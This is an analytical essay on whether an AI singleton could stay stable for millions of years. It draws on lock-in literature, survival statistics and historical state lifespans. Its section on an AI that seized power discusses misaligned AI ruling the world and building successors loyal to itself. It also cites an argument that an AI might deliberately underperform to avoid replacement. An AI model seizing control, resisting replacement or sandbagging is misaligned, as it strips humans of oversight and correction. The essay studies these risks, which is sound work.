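# Long-run stability of an AI singleton

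## What is an AI singleton, and what would make one stable?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any challenge to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to discussions of humanity's long-term future, borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In an AI singleton, the top agency is one AI system or many that share the same goals. People might build such an order to serve human aims, or an AI might impose it by taking power against human wishes. Either kind might last for millions, billions or even trillions of years, or it might break up, drift away from its original goals, destroy itself or run out of resources long before then.

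### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton's top agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Many singletons could exist at once, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

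Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Some of his cases have no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those cultures together would form an "agency" in the broad sense he intends. A moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers would also count, once enough people enforced it that everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

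A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain a huge variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by voting. A superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone. For Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A failing state today has neighbours who may invade it, take in its emigrants or offer a better example. A singleton has no neighbours, which removes both the usual threat of conquest and the usual sources of correction.

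The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely true than not. He points to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection, though he notes that cryptography could work against one forming. A decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could let one agency stop all others from catching up, and a catastrophe could create demand for world government, much as the world wars produced the League of Nations and the United Nations. Two decades later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) described a similar route, in which a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world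 government. These are mostly reasons to expect a singleton to form, and the historical trend in particular is no evidence about how long one would last.

Bostrom discusses duration only briefly, near the end of his note. He writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challengers from emerging.

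An obvious objection is that if a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its existence, then it is stable by definition. An order that fell to a revolt after a thousand years would never have been a singleton. Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) takes the point further. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that eliminates any agency regardless of what that agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. Candidates include the heat death of the universe, in which no information processing can take place, and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light. If even one such threat is real, no agency can prevent every threat, so strictly speaking nothing would count as a singleton.

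As an objection to the literal definition, this seems right. But Bostrom's "might be" makes sense only on a milder reading, where the power to prevent threats covers the threats that exist at a given time. From here on, "singleton" means an order that starts out dominant, meaning that no rival inside or outside it can overthrow it at the outset, and how long it lasts is an open question.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that an AI-run order could last for millions of years or more. It centres on a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. A singleton in the sense used here has the same dominance, but whether its agents would stay loyal for a million years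 is part of what is in dispute.

### What could last, and what could fail

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean roughly the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as chance. Stability can also be partial. If only the voters can change an institution's values, those values are stable against everything except the vote.

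Four features of a singleton could persist or fail separately:

- **The ruling agency.** The same AI system, or its recognised successors, stays in charge. A coup would end this.
- **Its goals.** The agency goes on pursuing what it pursued at the start, or what its earlier self would have endorsed.
- **Its unity.** One authority continues to settle disputes across the whole territory. Secession or civil war would end this even if every fragment survived.
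- **Its physical existence.** The machines, the stored information and the energy supply are still there.

A regime can stay in power while its ideology changes, as happened in China. The Communist Party has governed since 1949, but after Mao Zedong's death it turned from collective farming and central planning towards markets. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both communist China and the Soviet Union.

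Holden Karnofsky's definition of lock-in, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, covers "who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant" in a single phrase, although the Chinese case shows that one can change without the other. The difference between keeping power and keeping goals matters most for a singleton that people have built to serve them. If it stayed in power but its goals changed, they could not remove it, and it would pursue aims that nobody had chosen. If an AI had seized power against human wishes, the same drift might make things better or worse.

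How much change counts as failure is partly a matter of choice. *What is lock-in?*, a survey from the group Formation Research, treats the Great Wall of China as stable even though not every brick is still in its original place, and proposes setting error bounds case by case. Such bounds are much harder to set for goals than for walls, because a small change in a goal's wording could have large consequences, and an AI applying an old goal to a new situation may appear to have changed its goal when it has not.

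### Lock-in and path-dependence

Much of the literature discusses "lock-in" rather than "stability", and authors mean different things by it. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a definition from his book, in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

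They decline to use the definition because a change has to be impossible for someone. For example, designers might make a government of AI systems averse to a certain reform, so that the systems could enact it at any time but never would. Whether the reform is possible depends on whose options one counts and on what it means for such a system to have an option, and the definition doesn't specify either.

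Their own definition is based on uncertainty instead of abilities. A feature is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify. So would a scramble in which independent groups sent colonists in different directions and made global coordination permanently infeasible, though that lock-in would *exclude* a singleton. They acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

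William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows of but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the central cases, powerful agents could change course but won't. Defining lock-in as any state that persists also works poorly, since a loose standard of persistence includes things that are not lock-in, and a strict one excludes a society stuck in a permanent cycle of boom and bust. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

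MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence. Which of them won could matter a great deal far into the future, even if the system of government later changed dramatically. This kind of lasting influence is a weaker condition than stability, because the original regime and its goals may both be gone. So the founding of a singleton could be a momentous lock-in event in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's sense even if the singleton collapsed fairly soon. Riedel's earlier definition, which *What is lock-in?* reports, is at the other extreme. Under that definition, values are locked in if there is an AI singleton whose values do not change.

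### The hazard rate

Intuition is not much use for judging claims about a billion years. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, offers a simple tool. The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability per year that something fails, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate is constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is

S(T) = exp(−hT).

A singleton has an even chance of lasting *T* years when *hT* equals ln 2, or about 0.69. An even chance of lasting a billion years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion. At a yearly risk of one in a million, the chance of surviving a billion years is exp(−1000), or about 1 in 10^434.

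For all four features to last, the hazard for each must be even lower. The order fails as soon as any one of them does, so the separate hazards add up. If the four hazards were equal, each would have to be below about 1 in 5.8 billion a year.

David Thorstad makes a related point about human survival in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to reduce its extinction risk to about two in a million per century. Many writers on the subject put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Thorstad argues that modest-sounding claims about cumulative risk are true only if the risk in each period is extremely low, and the same caution applies to claims about a singleton's stability.

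Still, very low rates sometimes occur. The nautiloids, the group of shelled sea animals that includes the nautilus, have lasted about 500 million years. But they are an example chosen in hindsight because they survived when a great many other lineages died out, and they consist of countless separate animals living in different places.

A singleton with a constant hazard would be no safer in its millionth year than in its first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies this model to the rate at which AI agents fail at longer tasks. He compares it to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age. If a singleton had a half-life of a billion years, one could be 99 percent confident of its survival for only about 14 million years.

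When the hazard rises over time, the odds of survival fall quickly. The usual cause is wear or accumulated damage, and in humans the death rate rises exponentially in later life. If a singleton's yearly risk of failure began at one in a trillion and doubled every million years, it would have an even chance of failing within about 19 million years.

An advocate of very long stability would hope for a falling hazard. In *Survival Strategies*, David Eubanks (2008) starts from the fact that any constant yearly risk, however small, makes the chance of surviving forever zero. For that chance to be above zero, the yearly risk has to fall fast enough that its total over all years stays finite. If the first year's risk is 1 percent and each later year's is roughly 60 percent of the one before, the total equals about two and a half years at the starting level, and the chance of lasting forever is about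 97.5 percent.

Eubanks also describes a way to reduce the risk. Suppose someone stores data on one hard drive that has an even chance of surviving each year, adds another drive every year, and replaces any that fail. The data then has about a 29 percent chance of surviving forever. But this assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a giant comet impact, the chance that the data survives forever is zero again.

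MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is a political example of a falling hazard, in which the yearly risk of losing power declines over time. Leaders who can secure their power for ten years use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each stage carried a 1 percent risk of failure, reaching a billion years would take 27 stages, with about a 76 percent chance of getting through them all. Reaching a trillion would take only ten more. The weak point is the assumption that the risk per stage stays at 1 percent as the stages grow to hundreds of millions of years, since holding power for a decade is little evidence of that.

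In practice, nobody knows the failure rate. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that if the rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum *K*, the chance of surviving a long time *T* approaches 1/(KT), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential. If the maximum is one in a thousand a year, the chance of reaching a billion years is about one in a million. If the rate were known to be the average of that range, one in two thousand a year, the chance would be effectively zero. Almost all of the one-in-a-million chance comes from the possibility that the true rate is extremely low. An observer should also lower their estimate of the rate as years pass without a failure, even though the singleton itself has not become more stable.

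Ord adds that this only works if the rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate has a floor, the chance of survival eventually declines exponentially again. The lower the floor, the longer a singleton could realistically last. With a permanent risk of one in a trillion a year and no other dangers, a singleton would have a 99.9 percent chance of reaching a billion years and a 37 percent chance of reaching a trillion.

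## What is the case that one could be built to last?

The argument for very long stability is an engineering argument. Its proponents list what a lasting order would need and try to show that AI could supply each item. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they do not assume superintelligence. Given such AI, the argument runs:

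1. People could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. They could build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the goals themselves call for stopping.
3. A dominant institution could prevent anyone from disrupting it and could survive natural disasters.
4. So if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

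The conclusion is about what is feasible. The three say little about whether anyone would build such an institution, and they accept that almost nobody might want one whose goal they could never change.

On the first premise, the founders of a future institution could record their goals in far more detail than a written text allows, by storing a whole mind. It might be a human brain copied into software, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning how the founders would settle unusual cases. Later generations could ask it about technology invented after the founders' time, whereas the Bible doesn't contain enough to show what its writers would have said about modern inventions. Error correction and copies in many places would protect the stored mind from damage.

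The second premise depends on alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals its designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but they think the founders of a lasting institution would face an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so the founders would not have to control anything much smarter than themselves. A dominant institution could ban faster rivals, so it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying the inner workings of a single system for years before trusting it. A near match to the intended goals might also be enough. A system built to stop people using weapons of mass destruction would not need to judge every borderline case exactly as its designers would.

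However, a government could work slowly only once it was dominant. A government still racing a rival would risk losing if it spent years on one system, and if it won, it might already depend on AI that it did not understand.

Toby Ord estimates that the existential risk to humanity from all natural disasters combined is about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

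### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the first and third premises solid and the second somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability of goals, but they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

The case is strongest for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without economic growth or new technology. If it gave those up, it would rarely meet a situation that its founders had not considered. Lasting billions of years would be harder, because the institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. That would take technology that nobody has yet, and the institution might meet aliens. The universe might also behave in unexpected ways, since scientists have studied it for only a few hundred of its 13 billion years.

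Leaving aliens aside, they think it "more likely than not" that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

They concede three limits that good design could not remove. The institution might encounter an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. It would eventually run out of usable resources, under the second law of thermodynamics. Some event might also disrupt the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip", in which cosmic expansion tears matter apart, though standard cosmology does not predict one.

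Both probabilities are about whether a trillion-year society is possible for someone who tries hard enough. The chance that any particular singleton would last that long must be lower, because its founders would also have to want it to last, commit the resources and make no fatal mistake.

### Inhabitants who want something else

A singleton could last even if most of the people living under it did not share its goals. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could bring down a regime by refusing to cooperate. Under a singleton, loyal AI systems could command the military, produce energy and materials, and do everything else its survival required, so a general strike would not stop this work. Hostile inhabitants could threaten the singleton only by actively doing harm, and it could watch for that.

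A singleton could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe as wildly more than stability requires. It could also assign one AI to watch each person at all times, which is less extreme but still more than they think necessary. They estimate the cost of this from 2022 prices. Eight Nvidia A100 chips then rented for about $10 an hour and could together perform 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, which probably equals or exceeds the computing power of a human brain.

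At that price, one watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced in 2022, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. So the plan would be affordable only if prices fell or the economy grew a great deal. The price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year, but a sixfold fall would leave it above world output in 2022. The three expect AI to make computation cheaper and the world much richer, so that even constant surveillance would take up a small part of the economy.

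A cruder kind of surveillance is already feasible. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers an AI model that examines one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras in the United States. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. That is about $90 per American, a thousandth of the cost of a human-level watcher, and Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold every year. But a model that checks occasional frames would miss much that a mind following one person would notice. A singleton would probably screen everyone cheaply and watch only a few people closely.

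A singleton might not need to control very much. Its main task would be to stop anyone from acquiring weapons that could end its dominance. A rival army large enough to resist it would be hard to hide, and an attack could destroy it only by destroying every copy of everything important, worldwide. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a fragmented one. The singleton would also have to stop people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could build a rival power. Once it controlled all the space within reach, that danger would probably be gone.

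Censorship would usually be unnecessary, because a discontented population could not act on its discontent. But if some arguments could change the goals of the institution's own AI systems, it would have to keep those arguments from spreading. And if it relied on a less capable kind of AI because that kind had more stable goals, it would have to prevent anyone from developing a more capable kind.

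Disloyal AI systems would be harder to watch than people. An AI guard might not understand what a more capable system was doing, or why, so the institution would have to keep the best AI for itself or ban any AI better than its own. The $700 trillion estimate is little help here because it assumes that those being watched have human minds.

A singleton would be easier to keep stable if its inhabitants were digital people, meaning minds running as software. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes that whoever controlled the server could monitor and control everything about them, and program their world to reset if any key feature changed. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a future dictator would not need surveillance if the citizens had been designed to endorse the regime.

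A singleton can prevent revolt and still let people vote, and one built to serve its inhabitants might do so. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how such a singleton's goals could conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey its population, and leave people's beliefs and technologies alone. If a new technology leads the population to want a different system, the singleton has to give up one of these goals. An AI that had seized power and didn't care what its subjects wanted would not face that choice.

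### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a dominant country, company or coalition that wants to make a possibly very complex constitution permanent. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The AI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, defer to the AI when the text is unclear, and prevent anyone from building robots that do not do the same. The founders store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

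This plan doesn't require a single ruler. The constitution could set up a democracy and include a procedure for amendment. Without such a procedure, the AI would go on enforcing the founders' mistakes.

A country could do this within its own borders before any singleton existed, and the arrangement would become global if that country later dominated the world. Rival countries could also bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. The AI Futures Project's scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a treaty of this kind with AI systems among its parties. An AI called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and limits one rival AI to 25 percent of the resources of space and another to 50 percent, leaving the rest to human arrangements. Such an order could start as a bargain between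 AI systems that did not trust one another.

### Lock-in escape velocity

The founders would not need all of this at the start. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, a dominant power could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to develop more stable AI. It could also put off deciding which values to make permanent. This is how MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" would begin.

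Take the same doubling periods as before, 27 of which pass a billion years and 37 a trillion, but let the risk in the first be 5 percent. The outcome depends on what happens to the risk after that:

| Risk of losing power | Yearly risk in the first period | Yearly risk in the 27th period | Chance of passing a billion years | Chance of passing a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every period | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 13 billion | 25% | 15% |
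| 5% at first, then halving each period | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 900 million billion | 90% | 90% |

In the second case, nearly all the danger falls in the first four periods, which cover 150 years. A regime that survived them would almost certainly last.

But even the first case requires the yearly risk to fall by a factor of more than 60 million. Better surveillance and better AI could plausibly produce the early part of that fall. If the second case also included a fixed risk of one in a billion a year that no preparation could reduce, the chance of lasting a billion years would drop from 90 percent to about 24 percent.

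In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill adds that entrenchment can expand in scope as well as last longer. A group that at first wanted only to stay in power might later lock in particular laws or values, even if it never had a grand plan. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

MacAskill would like to use the same process to keep options open. A leading country might pause AI development for one month and then decide it needed another. Or a world convention might write a constitution that expired after a year, to give its members time to think about the next one. People who wanted a singleton to serve them could make its early versions temporary too, though they would have to trust whoever held power in the meantime to let them expire.

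### If an AI had seized power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the founders have solved alignment, and they decline to discuss whether an order could be stable after an AI takeover. They say only that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems would likely rule the world.

Much of their case also applies to such a ruler. Its goals already exist as data it can copy, and once it has won it is dominant by definition. Almost any goal would give it a reason to keep power. But it might lack a reliable way to make other AI systems share its goals. It exists because some training process failed to produce the goals its designers intended, and the same process could fail again if the ruler used it to build a successor.

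The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), imagines an AI whose goal gives it credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI and copies the goal exactly, the new AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the first AI now has a stronger competitor for the same steel. The first AI could tie both systems to a single shared score, but Salib thinks it would still face the same difficulty as humans, because a capable system develops its own subgoals during training and nobody can yet read them reliably.

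Salib argues that whether an AI would take the risk depends on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could improve itself but did not see the danger would go ahead. One that saw the danger before it could align the improved version would hold back. Salib thinks the second case is much more likely, since humans already see the danger and have not solved alignment.

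In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, copies of a system called Agent-3 make some attempt to align their successor, Agent-4, with their company's rules. They fail, partly because they cannot tell success from failure. The misaligned Agent-4 then plans to build an Agent-5 that is loyal to Agent-4 instead. The scenario treats this as a difficult technical problem that Agent-4 is capable of solving. *AI 2027 Response*, by Gatlen, argues that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without robust guarantees, and might deliberately underperform to avoid being replaced.

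*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI systems helping humans with alignment could begin by building something only slightly more capable than themselves, so they would at first face a problem much like ours. They would also have far more labour to spend on it, for example 10,000 copies of the best researchers, each running at ten times human speed. A misaligned AI could use the same method to build successors that share its own goals. But taking small steps would require many generations, and if each had a 1 percent chance of acquiring different goals, the original goals would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving 50 generations.

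An AI that already ruled could avoid most of this by refusing to build anything smarter. It would have no rivals to keep up with, and if human-level AI is enough to run a stable order, it could use copies of itself. Such an order might last millions of years on Earth, but to outlive the Earth, it might need technology that it could not develop without better AI.

Even if the ruling AI did build a successor and failed to align it, the singleton might survive. The new AI could take over the whole apparatus and rule in its place, which would keep the order united but replace its original goals.

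### Doubts about the whole idea

Software does not age. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes AI systems as potentially immortal and suggests that a group could use them to lock in its values. In a review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but people change what it does, and it "rots", becoming harder to keep working over time.

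This criticism is right about immortality alone, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also rely on dominance, which removes the competition, and on constant checks on the AI systems' goals. Hanson's examples lack both. A firm has rivals, and its staff leave and have to be replaced by different people.

In a later essay, MacAskill imagines a regime without that turnover, in which Stalin has copied his mind into software and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Even this regime might not be stable, since each copy might want to be in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of a human mind could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness, which is one reason they prefer newly designed AI.

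The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. An unchanged thirty-year-old program fails because the machines and tasks around it have changed. A singleton that kept its surroundings from changing could avoid this, but one that spread through the galaxy would keep pursuing its old goals in new conditions. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

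Hanson thinks the only AI takeover scenario that comes close to working is "foom", in which a single AI improves so fast that it soon outmatches everyone else combined, and he is sceptical of it. His scepticism is a reason to doubt that a singleton will form, but it is little evidence about how long one would last. He thinks lock-in is possible, and warns that central powers strong enough to regulate competition between nations might cause it. Even then, he would not expect it to last forever, because he thinks Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

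Karnofsky believes that lock-in is a real possibility, but he is far from confident and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to weaken many of the forces that have kept societies changing, such as ageing, natural shocks and the limited reach of governments. He thinks competition between societies is the force most likely to remain. It might end if one society gained a decisive lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. A singleton starts without such competition, so competition would threaten its stability only if new rivals appeared, from its own colonies or from outside.

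Karnofsky also argues that time favours lock-in, because a society that rejects it in one century can choose it in the next, while one that adopts it even for a few years may never get out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about any society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state. But how far time favours lock-in depends on how rarely locked-in societies open up again. If societies lock in at a yearly rate *a* and open up at a yearly rate *b*, then in the long run they spend a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their time locked in. That is half the time if the two rates are equal, and 99.9 percent if opening up is a thousand times rarer than locking in. The argument therefore cannot show that lock-in lasts, because a low *b* is one of its premises.

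## Would it escape what broke up past states and empires?

Nobody has observed a locked-in society for long enough to learn how often one opens up again. The closest available evidence comes from ordinary states and empires, whose lifespans several researchers have studied using survival analysis. Hardly any state in their samples lasted more than 2,000 years. An AI singleton could last for millions of years only if it escaped nearly everything that ended those states.

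### How long states have lasted

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) covers 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, they lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans followed an exponential curve. A constant hazard rate produces this pattern, meaning that an empire in its 200th year was as likely to fall as one in its 20th.

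Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, checked this against 168 empires from the past five thousand years. These empires lasted longer, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, but an exponential curve again fit their lifespans, with no statistically significant departure from it (p = 0.71). This doesn't prove that the hazard was constant, and the test was lenient because Ciliberti had fitted the curve to the same data.

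In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues report a different pattern among 324 premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then stayed roughly level. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), members of the team add that the states existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and that 291 polities in a separate database showed the same pattern. The pattern also held when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The two findings differ less than they seem to, since a sample of 41 could easily miss a rise confined to the first two centuries.

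Luke Kemp, who compiled the dates for the main dataset, counts a state as ended when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. Some of these endings were full collapses, but others were coups, changes of dynasty or shifts such as Rome's from republic to empire (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). The data are therefore a fair guide to how often a ruling agency or its form of government changes, but they overstate how often a whole civilisation collapses.

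The results also depend on which states are included. Kemp left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were unclear, including Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Venetian Empire. Ciliberti includes both, and they are among the five longest-lived states in his sample, at about 2,000 years and just over 1,000. Leaving out long-lived states makes older states look more likely to fall than they were.

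At Ciliberti's average, an empire's yearly risk of ending is about 1 in 300. A singleton would need a yearly risk about 4,800 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years, and about 4.8 million times lower for a billion years. Removing most of the historical causes would therefore not be enough. A singleton that removed 99 percent of the risk would last about 30,000 years on average.

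History can't show whether such low rates are possible, because no past state covered the world or had an army and civil service made up of copies of one mind. The number of separate states has fallen, though. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) estimates that over 5,000 years, a count that gives large states more weight fell from close to a million to 24 when size is measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when it is measured by population.

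The historical record is also too short. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted a combined 50,000 years or so. Even if none of them had fallen, the yearly risk of collapse could still be as high as 1 in 17,000, which is far too high for a state to be likely to last a million years.

### What the hazard curve implies

A constant hazard suggests that the danger comes mostly from outside, either from random shocks or from rivals that keep adapting. Ciliberti notes that some scholars stress the second explanation, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. On this view, an empire does not become safer as it gains experience, because its neighbours gain experience too. A singleton has no neighbours, so it would escape much of the historical risk if this explanation is right.

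A rising hazard suggests internal decay. Scheffer and colleagues mention environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the many to benefit a few. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, their co-author Tim Kohler says droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. A singleton with no enemies could still decay in this way.

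The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest provide some direct evidence of wear. They went through crises that ended around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and shortly before each collapse their population recovered more slowly from shocks such as drought. The first farmers of Europe showed the same slowing. But Marten Scheffer, who led the study, says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that such data do not exist for most premodern states. The survival statistics do not show why any state fell.

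It is also unclear why the risk stops rising after two centuries. States may stop wearing down, or the fragile ones may mostly be gone by then, leaving sturdier ones that are still ageing but started from a lower risk. In the second case, a singleton's own risk could keep rising even though the average for old states stays flat.

Very long survival would need a hazard that falls over time, and neither pattern shows that. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* offers some support for a falling hazard. It cites Francis Fukuyama's point that the United States had far more success rebuilding Japan and Germany after the Second World War than building states from scratch, and attributes this to their long history of statehood. But in both countries a tradition of government survived the war, while the regimes that had led them into it did not.

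### Conquest and foreign example

The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. A singleton would not face conquest from outside as long as it had no rival within reach. The same would be true of a world government run by people.

Other countries can also undermine a regime by example. Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Isolation can protect a policy for a long time. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton would face no foreign examples, although its inhabitants could still compare it with the past or with imagined societies.

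It is hard to estimate how much of the historical risk this would remove. Ciliberti thinks large empires probably fell to rare outside events, such as a massive invasion, a major climate crisis or a natural catastrophe. But he infers this from how well a simple growth model fits the size of empires over time, and did not count the causes of individual collapses.

### Succession and death

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argues that the stability of a totalitarian world order depends heavily on succession. He argues, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that past totalitarian regimes ended either through military defeat or because a new leader relaxed the system after the old one died or stepped down. After Stalin died in 1953, for example, Nikita Khrushchev began de-Stalinisation, and Caplan observes that the regime killed far fewer of its own people (Econlib,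 2005). Caplan has estimated an 80 percent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagrees. In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes a statistical model of how a leader's age affects the chance of losing power. Using data on past authoritarian rulers, he estimated that if they did not age, they would stay in power on average only four years longer than the typical 12 or so. A new dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls once he gets rid of competitors, and then rises slowly, only partly because of ageing. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most are brought down by members of their own inner circle.

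Caplan and Sandberg are partly measuring different things. Sandberg estimates how long one person rules, while Caplan is mainly interested in whether a regime keeps its ideology. Regimes often outlast their rulers. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was still intact a year later, compared with 43 percent when dictators left in other ways, including coups and civil wars. Stalin's death fits both accounts, since it changed what the Soviet regime did but left the Communist Party in power for another 38 years.

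Sandberg's average is also a poor guide to the rare dictator who might hold on for centuries. All his data come from rulers who aged, so the model has to be extrapolated to estimate how an ageless one would fare at 150. The estimate of four extra years also assumes that ending ageing would leave the rest of dictatorship unchanged, including the inner circle. An AI singleton would change the inner circle as well as ending ageing. If its officials and soldiers were reliably loyal, the most common way for a dictator to fall would disappear along with old age, and the combined effect could be much larger than four years.

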